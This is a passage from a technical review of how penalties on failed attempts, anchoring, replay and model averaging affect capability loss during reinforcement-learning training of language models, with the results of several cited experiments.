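Here $c$ is the number of passing attempts out of $G$, and $r_i$ is 0 for a failed attempt. If every attempt fails, the weight is zero, because there is no sign that the model has a better answer to move toward.

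Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for up to 150 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. They compared NOPO with GRPO, entropy minimization, and Zhu and colleagues' weighted method, which reduces rewards to a tenth. The averages in the table cover five benchmarks: three of programming, one of logic puzzles and one of olympiad problems. They used complete tests or known answers to determine the final scores.

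| Training | Average pass@16, 4B | Average pass@16, 8B | CodeContests pass@1, 4B | CodeContests pass@512, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 44.9% | 25.0% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 48.9% | 48.3% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Entropy minimization | 47.2% | 44.9% | 25.1% | 51.5% |
| Rewards reduced to a tenth | 50.7% | 48.8% | 22.4% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 52.9% | 52.1% | 26.9% | 67.0% |

NOPO solved the most problems when it had many attempts, but GRPO was far better with one attempt, even though it rewarded some wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, a third programming benchmark, NOPO's pass@1 was 25.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 26.0%.

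For each of these benchmarks, the final test used the same problems as training, although training used only the weaker checks. Results on other benchmarks are therefore more informative. After training on TACO, the 4B model's average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks rose from 32.8% to 41.4%.

### What limits the penalty in NOPO

In transfer tests of the method's parts, plain penalties on failures reached 38.7%, and the NPO loss without the group weight reached 38.5%. The NPO loss, which fades with $\Delta$, therefore made no visible difference by itself, and the gain came from adding the group weight.

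On-policy sampling probably explains why. NPO weakens the penalty on answers that have become less likely than they were in the starting model, but the current model seldom produces such answers. The average of $\Delta$ over all fresh samples is the KL divergence from the starting model, with the current model as $P$, which can't be negative. Typical weights therefore stay near 1 or rise toward their maximum of 2. The limit was designed for a fixed dataset, where training keeps reusing the same answer after its probability has fallen.

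NOPO's group weight multiplies each failure's penalty by the fraction of the group that passed. In a group of eight, that is 0.25 with 2 passes and 0.75 with 6. Dr. GRPO gives the same penalties by subtracting the group's average reward. Apart from the NPO factor and details of averaging over tokens, NOPO is Dr. GRPO without the rewards for passes.

On fresh samples, removing the rewards doesn't remove their average effect, so wrong programs that pass the public tests should gain probability too. Yet on CodeContests, the share of wrong programs among those that passed the public tests fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO and rose with GRPO. The two methods weight prompts differently and produce different noise, and the runs made several updates per batch, so the average effect on fresh samples doesn't fully describe these runs.

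The limit also didn't keep training stable indefinitely. Xu and colleagues warn that entropy may diverge during long training dominated by penalties, and they used the last checkpoint saved before they saw it diverge. The sampling settings may contribute, because the software sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens, and only from those in the top 80% of the probability. Tokens outside that range never appeared in a failed attempt, so training never penalized them directly, while every penalty on a sampled token raised their logits. Over many steps, this could make the model's choices increasingly random.

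With 512 attempts at each problem, a 4B model trained with NOPO still solved 120 of the 122 CodeContests problems and 73 of the 74 LiveCodeBench problems that the original model could solve. It also solved 40 and 16 new ones, respectively. This shows little loss in programming, though there is no matching count for GRPO. NOPO's tests cover problem solving and don't measure an ability like translation. The same is true of the tests of NTHR, ResRL and TACA, which limit penalties on selected tokens.

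### Bounding the penalty on added failures

Some methods create extra failures for the model to learn from. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from answering questions about an image without using it. They blacked out the parts of the image that mattered most to the answer, let the current model respond, and picked a wrong response. Training then penalized that response as an answer to the complete image. The model might never have given that response to the complete image, so the penalty is partly off-policy even though the current model wrote the text.

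They limited these penalties in two ways. A filter discarded a response if, given the complete image, it was no more likely than the least likely ordinary attempt, or if it was longer than all of them. The advantage of each remaining response was then set to minus the smallest absolute advantage in the ordinary group:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Ordinary failure | Added failure |
|---|---|---|
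| 2 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −2.65 | −0.38 |

The bound matters on prompts that the model usually solves. When Liu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model without the bound, entropy collapsed late in the run and the gradients grew sharply. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model without the filter, answer length and KL divergence grew rapidly.

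The collapse is consistent with the squeezing effect, and the filter removed the kind of unlikely text that can cause it. Of 100 sampled responses that the filter removed for low likelihood, 30 contained degenerate text and 10 described the blacked-out patches.

The evidence for both limits comes from training curves, which show that the limits stabilized these runs but do not show whether they protected other abilities. The evidence also covers only the added failures. Ordinary failures kept their full penalties of up to −2.65 and training remained stable, so the ablation gives no reason to think that GRPO's own penalties need the same bound.

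The complete method did slightly better than DAPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, at reading charts (82.6% vs. 81.7%) and answering general questions about images (55.8% vs. 54.5%). These results don't include the starting model, so they wouldn't reveal a loss common to both methods. They also don't isolate the effect of the bound, because they compare whole methods.

### Dropping outdated failures

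A simpler limit is to skip the penalty when an attempt has become too off-policy. DeepSeek (2025) released its V3.2 model in December with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, that describes such a rule. Training gives a failed attempt of $T$ tokens no reward or penalty update if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} \;>\; \delta$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the attempt and $\delta$ is a chosen threshold. The sum is large when the attempt's tokens have become much less likely since then. As Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, explains, the rule drops only attempts that have a negative advantage and are also too off-policy. Old successes still count.

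The new rule stops training from further lowering the probability of an answer that the model has already become unlikely to give, which is where theory predicts the most harm. GRPO's ordinary clipping, as the report writes it, acts on single tokens, so it can leave penalties on other tokens in the same failed attempt, whereas the new rule removes them all.

Dropping failures also changes the balance between reward and penalty on steps that successful and failed attempts share. Suppose all eight pump attempts begin with the same search, two succeed, and the rule drops three of the six failures. With equal token weights, the successes push the search up by 3.46 and the remaining failures push it down by 1.73, so the search gains probability instead of staying level. Like Arnal and colleagues' lowered baseline, the rule leaves more reward than penalty in the update, and some of its benefit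 could come from extra imitation of past successes.

The average in the rule can miss large changes. If half the tokens in an attempt have doubled in probability and the rest have halved, the logarithms of these changes average to zero and the attempt looks perfectly on-policy. *MusaCoder* (2026), which describes a model for writing GPU code, therefore measures the size of each change regardless of its direction.

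*DeepSeek-V3.2* presents the rule as a way to stabilize training and tolerate off-policy updates, but includes no comparison that isolates its effect. *F-TIS* (2026) compares training with and without a similar filter, in a system where different models share their attempts. The filter dropped failed attempts whose KL divergence exceeded 50, though these attempts still counted in the group's advantage calculation. It prevented the collapse seen without it and brought performance close to the baseline. This is good evidence that failed attempts from older versions of a model or from other models can destabilize training, but the comparison measures only validation performance on the training task.

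Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *BAPO* that samples with negative advantages dominate the gradient in off-policy training and suppress useful behavior. They adapt the clipping limits to restore the balance between rewards and penalties. This is also an argument about stable learning. Preventing a general collapse could help unrelated abilities, but the argument doesn't establish that they survive when training appears stable.

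DeepSeek also addressed a mismatch that may have affected NOPO, in which training considers tokens that the sampler could never have drawn. It records which tokens were available during sampling and applies the same restriction when computing the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* credits the avoidance of catastrophic forgetting to training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together in a single stage, not to this change or the dropped penalties.

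## Trials of anchoring and replay

Anchoring and replay aim to limit damage to a model's old abilities without changing the penalties. They counter harmful changes from both rewards and penalties, so a developer can use them without knowing which caused the damage. Some of the most detailed trials used game-playing agents, because researchers can test an agent's skills one level at a time.

### Skills that an agent stops practicing

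In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) took agents that already knew part of a task and trained them to do all of it. One task was NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon with a new layout each time. The starting agent had learned by imitating a rule-based bot, AutoAscend, and scored about 5,000 points. It copied the bot imperfectly and rarely left the first level, so reinforcement learning at first gave it almost no practice on deeper levels. With plain finetuning, its score fell and didn't recover.

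Wołczyk and colleagues tried three protections on NetHack. One was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes it costly to change important weights. The other two anchor the agent's outputs by adding a penalty of

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

where $\pi_*$ is the starting agent, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent in training and $s$ is a game state. The two methods differ in $d$, the source of the states. Kickstarting takes them from the current agent's own games. Behavioral cloning takes them from stored games, which for NetHack meant about 8,000 of AutoAscend's.

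Kickstarting did best on NetHack, raising the score above 10,000, twice the previous record for a neural network. Behavioral cloning also beat the old record, but the agent with EWC deteriorated after some training.

Kickstarting had a weakness that the total score did not show. Wołczyk and colleagues also started agents from games saved at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon that earns no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. The kickstarted agent struggled to keep its skill at the puzzle because its own early games never reached it. Behavioral cloning continued to train the agent on the puzzle using the bot's games.

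In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms, the agent first learned to play from Room 7 onward and then had to play from the beginning. During plain finetuning, its success rate in Room 7 dropped while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its old level. Behavioral cloning and EWC both kept the Room 7 success rate stable, and behavioral cloning gave the best overall score. Kickstarting failed completely, because it made the agent imitate the starting agent in rooms the latter had never seen.

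The pattern was similar for a simulated robot that had to complete four tasks in a row and already knew the last two. With behavioral cloning, it completed all four in 80% of attempts. A fourth protection, which kept examples of the old tasks in the training data, came second, ahead of EWC. Plain finetuning was hardly better than training from scratch.

Wołczyk and colleagues traced the forgetting step by step in a toy agent that must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. The agent moves right with probability $\sigma(w \cdot o + b)$, where $o$ is its observation, and at first it can only do the walk home. If its tendency to go left comes mainly from $b$, which has the same effect in both phases, then learning to walk right toward the apple raises $b$, and the agent loses its ability to return home without ever having failed at it. An agent that relies on $w$ forgets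 less, because the effect of $w$ depends on the observation.

Like kickstarting, the KL penalty in language-model reinforcement learning compares two models only on the current model's own attempts, so it misses differences that don't show up in those attempts. For example, if no attempt at a mathematics problem contains Portuguese, the penalty does not measure how the models differ in Portuguese.

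These game experiments measured only skills that the new task eventually needs. They also don't separate the effects of rewards from those of penalties, since every agent trained on both good and bad outcomes.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) trained a large robot model with PPO alone, with PPO plus a KL penalty toward a supervised model, and with PPO plus replay of the demonstrations used to train that supervised model. The penalty and the replay were both gradually reduced to zero by step 300,000. After a million steps, the average success rate in unfamiliar conditions was 64% with plain PPO, 74% with replay and 77% with the KL penalty. Plain PPO took two million steps to reach 77%.

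This result mainly shows faster learning. The model in training was not a copy of the supervised model, so the penalty gave it skills it lacked instead of protecting ones it had. When Poyarkov and colleagues trained the supervised model itself with plain PPO, its success rate was 69% after a million steps.

### The alignment tax

Replay entered language-model reinforcement learning early. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences with PPO and added a term for ordinary text from pretraining:

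$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual objective, including a KL penalty, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the old text. Phan and colleagues describe the extra term as a way to reduce ability loss and to limit drift more than a KL penalty alone does.

Language models can lose earlier abilities when they are trained on human preferences, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax". In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data is public. They trained the model to be helpful and harmless, then tested its common sense, reading comprehension and translation from French.

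In their main experiments, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model then trained on that answer alone. This method doesn't penalize the other answers, but translation and reading comprehension still kept getting worse as the reward rose, while common sense first improved and then declined. Rewarding good answers was therefore enough to damage an unrelated ability, even when the answers came fresh from the current model. Chen and colleagues, however, found little forgetting with a similar method on other tasks.

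The remedies were early stopping, LoRA, a penalty on changes in the weights, a penalty on changes in the outputs, and model averaging. The weight penalties were plain sums of absolute or squared changes, without EWC's importance values. Model averaging finishes the training and then moves the weights part of the way back:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model before preference training, $\theta$ is the model after it, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Every remedy reduced the tax and also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

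The curvature approximation suggests why moving partway back to the original weights can undo most of the damage while keeping most of the gain. If an old ability started at its optimum, its damage grows with the square of the distance moved, so going halfway back leaves a quarter of it. If the new task's loss is also quadratic and training has reached its minimum, going halfway back keeps three quarters of the gain. But this reasoning applies to any method that shortens the movement, so it doesn't explain why averaging beat the penalties on weight changes.

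Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, that averaging helps most in layers where the two kinds of task rely on similar features. In their tests, averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the old abilities. They therefore developed a version that chooses a separate $\alpha$ for each part of the network.

They also tried replay, with up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. It did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, which they think is probably because even the largest sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Replay on this scale also adds a lot of computation, whereas averaging needs almost none once training is finished.

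### Replay with changing weights

Replay raises the question of how much each kind of old material should count. RECAP, the remedy that Phan and colleagues propose for reasoning models that read images, adjusts this during training. For each objective $k$, such as correct answers or correct formatting, it compares the average loss over a recent window of steps, $\mu_k$, with the average over the window before that, $\tilde\mu_k$. It also measures how much the loss fluctuates, $\sigma_k$. The weight of each objective is then

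$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k} + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of objectives and $T$, usually 5, evens out the weights. An objective counts more while its loss is falling or unstable and less once it has settled. The model soon learns the answer format, for example, so formatting loses weight.

With these settings, the adjustments are small. After about 100 steps, the score $s_k$ is roughly 1 for formatting and roughly 1.3 for reasoning accuracy. If these were the only objectives, their weights would be 0.97 and 1.03. The differences can be larger early in training. An objective whose loss has just fallen to a third of its earlier level gets about 1.5 times the weight of one whose loss has stalled.

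Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems while replaying general data for two other skills, locating objects in pictures and reading text in images. They trained object location with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate locations, and text reading with ordinary next-token training. The table shows four of the nine benchmarks. LISA and OCRBench v2 test the replayed skills, while MathVision and MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, test reasoning.

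| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 9.5 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 24.9 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 22.1 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 18.4 |
| Smaller replay set | 64.8 | 35.5 | 31.9 | 23.4 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 25.1 |

Replay with equal weights restored the model's ability to locate objects but lowered its scores on the reasoning tests by two to three points. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reasoning scores further and helped little on LISA. No run used the KL penalty alone, so we can't tell from the table whether it works better than replay.

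RECAP did not have this drawback, and it beat replay with equal weights on all nine benchmarks. Such a consistent lead is surprising because the weights differ so little for most of the training. Repeated runs would help show how much of the lead is due to chance. RECAP also shortened the model's reasoning from about 67 words per question to 27.

LISA and OCRBench v2 were also the only benchmarks on which reasoning-only training had lowered scores. The experiment therefore shows that replay can preserve a skill that would otherwise decline, but not that it protects abilities the developer didn't think to include. Replaying a skill wasn't always enough to preserve it, since the model read text slightly worse with equally weighted replay than with no replay.

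### Keeping pretraining data in the mix

Training on broader data is the obvious way to cover abilities nobody has listed. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by mixing ordinary text into several stages of training.

A model of 124 million parameters was pretrained and taught logic puzzles about which floor each person in a building lives on. Some versions learned from worked solutions after pretraining. Others saw the solutions during the last part of pretraining, when every batch still contained its usual web text. Held-out loss measures how badly a model predicts web text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

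| Puzzle training | Held-out loss | General benchmarks | Familiar kinds of puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.54 | 42.4% | 0% |
| Afterwards, 510 million tokens | 4.14 | 38.5% | 65% |
| Mixed in, 534 million tokens | 2.54 | 41.9% | 17% |
| Mixed in, 2.14 billion tokens | 2.54 | 42.0% | 52% |

The second row shows the version with separate puzzle training that forgot least. Mixing prevented nearly all the damage, but the model learned much less from a similar amount of puzzle text. Interleaved learning was also slower but far less destructive in the penguin experiment by McClelland and colleagues. After reinforcement learning, though, the best mixed versions overtook the best separately trained ones.

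Song and colleagues then tested whether to keep pretraining text in the training data during reinforcement learning itself. They tried eight configurations, all of which replayed worked puzzle solutions. Held-out loss ended between 2.57 and 2.62 without pretraining text. Including the text kept the loss between 2.53 and 2.55, close to its value before reinforcement learning. The average on five general benchmarks improved in seven of the eight configurations, always by less than 0.7 points. Puzzle accuracy fell in most comparisons.

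A larger experiment trained a 760-million-parameter model on mathematics with 12,000 reinforcement learning updates. The added text came from a 240-million-token corpus with 24 components, including web pages, code, mathematics and reasoning traces. The corpus had the same composition as the text from the end of the model's earlier training. SciQ contains science questions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

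| Added text, share of tokens | Mathematics | Programming | SciQ | MMLU | Change in held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 16.5% | 51.0% | 37.0% | – |
| 0% | 24.8% | 20.3% | 50.2% | 37.1% | +0.074 |
| 0.5% | 24.3% | 16.5% | 62.0% | 40.0% | −0.087 |
| 2% | 24.0% | 15.4% | 67.0% | 40.7% | −0.127 |
| 5% | 23.9% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 40.8% | −0.147 |
| 2% at first, none after the midpoint | 24.8% | 18.9% | 64.3% | 40.1% | −0.063 |

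Even when only one token in 200 came from the added text, it more than reversed the rise in held-out loss and lowered the mathematics score by only half a point. The SciQ score rose well above its starting level, so the model was learning new things from the added text as well as retaining old ones. Part of that gain may come from practice with the format, because an answer counts as correct only if it begins with the right option's label.

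The added text lowered the programming score, removing the gain of almost four points from reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though about a quarter of the text came from sources of code. At a constant 0.5%, leaving those sources out raised the score from 16.5% to 18.7%, so data about an ability can evidently lower the score for that ability. This is possibly because predicting ordinary code files, comments and fragments is a different task from writing a complete function on request. Stopping the added text halfway through training restored more than half of the lost programming gain and kept most of the improvement on SciQ.

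Song and colleagues also ran the same mathematics training without added text but with a KL penalty toward the starting model, at three strengths. Stronger penalties reduced the rise in loss on held-out text, but the strongest also substantially reduced mathematics accuracy. All five mixtures they compared scored higher on MMLU than any run with a KL penalty. However, the weaker KL penalties did better on programming, and neither approach was consistently better on another science test, ARC-Challenge.

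The design of the comparison partly favors replay. A KL penalty can at best preserve the model's original abilities, while added text can improve them, so a higher MMLU score doesn't necessarily mean better retention. The held-out loss also favors replay because it is measured on the same kind of text as the replay data. Even so, the penalty applied only to attempts at mathematics problems, and a weak penalty left the model free to drift on other text.

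### Preparing a model for later finetuning

All these remedies work only if the person finetuning the model uses them. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead train the model beforehand so that later finetuning on any data does less harm. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximizes the lowest average reward among all models within a certain KL divergence of the current one.

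That worst case has a simple form. Among all models at a given distance, the one with the lowest reward shifts probability toward low-scoring answers in proportion to $e^{-r/\lambda}$. The training objective for each prompt becomes

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ prepares for larger changes. If a model solves a problem 75% of the time and rewards are 0 or 1, the objective is 0.70 for $\lambda = 2$ and 0.27 for $\lambda = 0.2$. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the ordinary average reward of 0.75.

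FRPO builds on the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Leaving aside a small statistical correction, the gradient for right-or-wrong rewards multiplies that version's advantages by

$$\frac{\lambda\,(1-e^{-1/\lambda})}{1-p\,(1-e^{-1/\lambda})}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. With $\lambda = 2$, the factor is 0.87 when 2 of 8 attempts succeed and 1.20 when 7 do. A lone failure among eight attempts then gets −1.05 instead of −0.875, and the rewards for that prompt grow by the same factor. FRPO also removes the limit on how far one batch can lower the probability of a failed attempt. It therefore penalizes failures on easy prompts more heavily than GRPO does, and with less restraint.

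Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with both methods, then used SFT with LoRA to train the resulting models on 25,000 programming examples. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and on MBPP+, a programming benchmark.

| Mathematics training | MATH500 before SFT | MATH500 after SFT | MBPP+ after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 4$ | 73.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
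| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 73.4% | 59.3% | 61.7% |

The GRPO model ended well below the 56.6% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored before any of this training. The FRPO model with $\lambda = 2$ kept about half of its improvement and learned programming equally well. The scores after SFT are averages over three finetuning runs, but they still don't change smoothly with $\lambda$, which suggests that the mathematics training also varied from run to run.

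The method that penalized failures on easy prompts more heavily produced the more durable skill, which is some evidence against the idea that heavy penalties leave a skill fragile. Perhaps heavier penalties on prompts the model nearly always solves strengthen the skill enough that later training can weaken it without much harm. But FRPO also changes the rewards and the clipping, so the heavier penalties may not be the cause, and the later damage came from SFT.

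FRPO also preserved more of a model's refusals of harmful requests than GRPO did after finetuning on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. A related method, sharpness-aware minimization, guards against the worst small change in the weights instead of the worst change in the outputs. It preserved the safety score better than GRPO alone but less well than FRPO. FRPO seems to protect only what the reward measures. In a test with Mistral, finetuning on school mathematics lowered the programming score from 31.1% to 24.4% in the model trained with FRPO and from 32.3% to 24.4% in the one trained with GRPO.

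### Weights, outputs or data

The trials used different models and tasks, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking of the remedies, but they do show what each one requires and where it tends to fail.

| | Cost during training | Old data needed | Effect on the new task | Abilities nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring weights | Low computation; extra memory | None for a plain penalty; representative examples for EWC | Lower reward in the trial by Lin and colleagues | A plain penalty restrains all changes; EWC misses abilities absent from its examples |
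| Anchoring outputs by KL | The old model must process every attempt | None if the attempts come from the new task | Large loss only with the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried | Indirect protection, through shared weights |
| Replay | Extra text in every batch | Yes | From a small gain to a loss of a few points | Depends on how varied the data are |

For a model with seven billion weights stored in two bytes each, a copy of the old weights takes 14 gigabytes. EWC stores this copy and another 14 gigabytes of importance values, but adds little computation per step. A KL penalty also requires the old copy and has to run it. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest EWC when computation is the main constraint, although another method beat it in every task they tried. In the toy problem by Shenfeld and colleagues, importance-weighted changes to the weights also predicted forgetting poorly,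 which is another reason to test EWC on the model in question before relying on it.

A plain penalty on weight changes comes closest to protecting all of a model's abilities, because a model whose weights haven't changed keeps every ability it had. But the penalty restricts harmless changes as much as harmful ones. Model averaging protects an equally broad range of abilities and is easy to try, since a developer can test several values of $\alpha$ after a single training run. It is also the only one of these remedies that doesn't have to be in place before training starts.

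Of these methods, a KL penalty is the easiest to add to an existing run but the least certain to help with unrelated abilities, since Chen and colleagues and Lai and colleagues got mixed results when they removed it. A developer could strengthen it by also measuring the divergence on general text, as behavioral cloning did with old game states. This needs old prompts but no correct answers, because the starting model supplies the target.

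Replay has the strongest results in language models, but the results depend on which data is replayed. Phan and colleagues knew which skills were at risk and replayed data for those skills. Song and colleagues used a broad mixture, which can protect an ability nobody has identified, as long as some of the text requires it. A model could still lose the ability to use a rare programming library or a minor language without much effect on the average loss over 24 kinds of text. To check for this, a developer would have to deliberately leave some abilities out of the replay data and test them afterwards.

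A reasonable first attempt at reinforcement learning on mathematics or tool use would be to add broad text at around 0.5% of the tokens, track programming and other skills separately, and compare the result with an averaged model. The best evidence for 0.5% comes from a model with under a billion parameters, so a larger model may need a different percentage.

### Protection from negative updates

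None of these trials shows that anchoring or replay protects a model specifically from negative updates. The main experiments by Lin and colleagues used no negative updates, and neither did the mixtures that Song and colleagues tested. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeeded, Song and colleagues gave each success a weight of 4 and each failure a weight of zero. Held-out loss still rose by 0.074 when they added no text, so penalties did not cause the drift that replay repaired.

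Song and colleagues also trained a conventional version that did penalize failures, giving each one an advantage of −1. Its held-out loss rose by only 0.047. That version had trained on the 240 million tokens of general text before reinforcement learning and used fresh attempts, whereas the other runs could use attempts dozens of updates old. Either difference could explain the smaller rise, so the result doesn't show that penalties are harmless.

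Phan et al. and Wołczyk et al. used algorithms that penalize failures, but neither group ran a version without the penalties. Replaying successful tool calls in TACA improved accuracy, but that study also lacked a version without the penalties, so it is unclear what the replay repaired.

In theory, anchoring and replay should both help limit damage from penalties, because their effects depend on the current weights, regardless of what changed them. Replay could also help with shared steps if its data include them. For example, it could train the model on correct catalogue searches while GRPO penalizes the failed pump attempts that contain the same searches.

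Testing this would take four runs, with and without penalties and with and without replay, all stopped at the same accuracy on the new task. Suppose that without replay the model loses four points in Portuguese with penalties and two without them, and that with replay it loses one point either way. Replay would then have saved three points with penalties and one without, so two of the three points would have come from countering the penalties.
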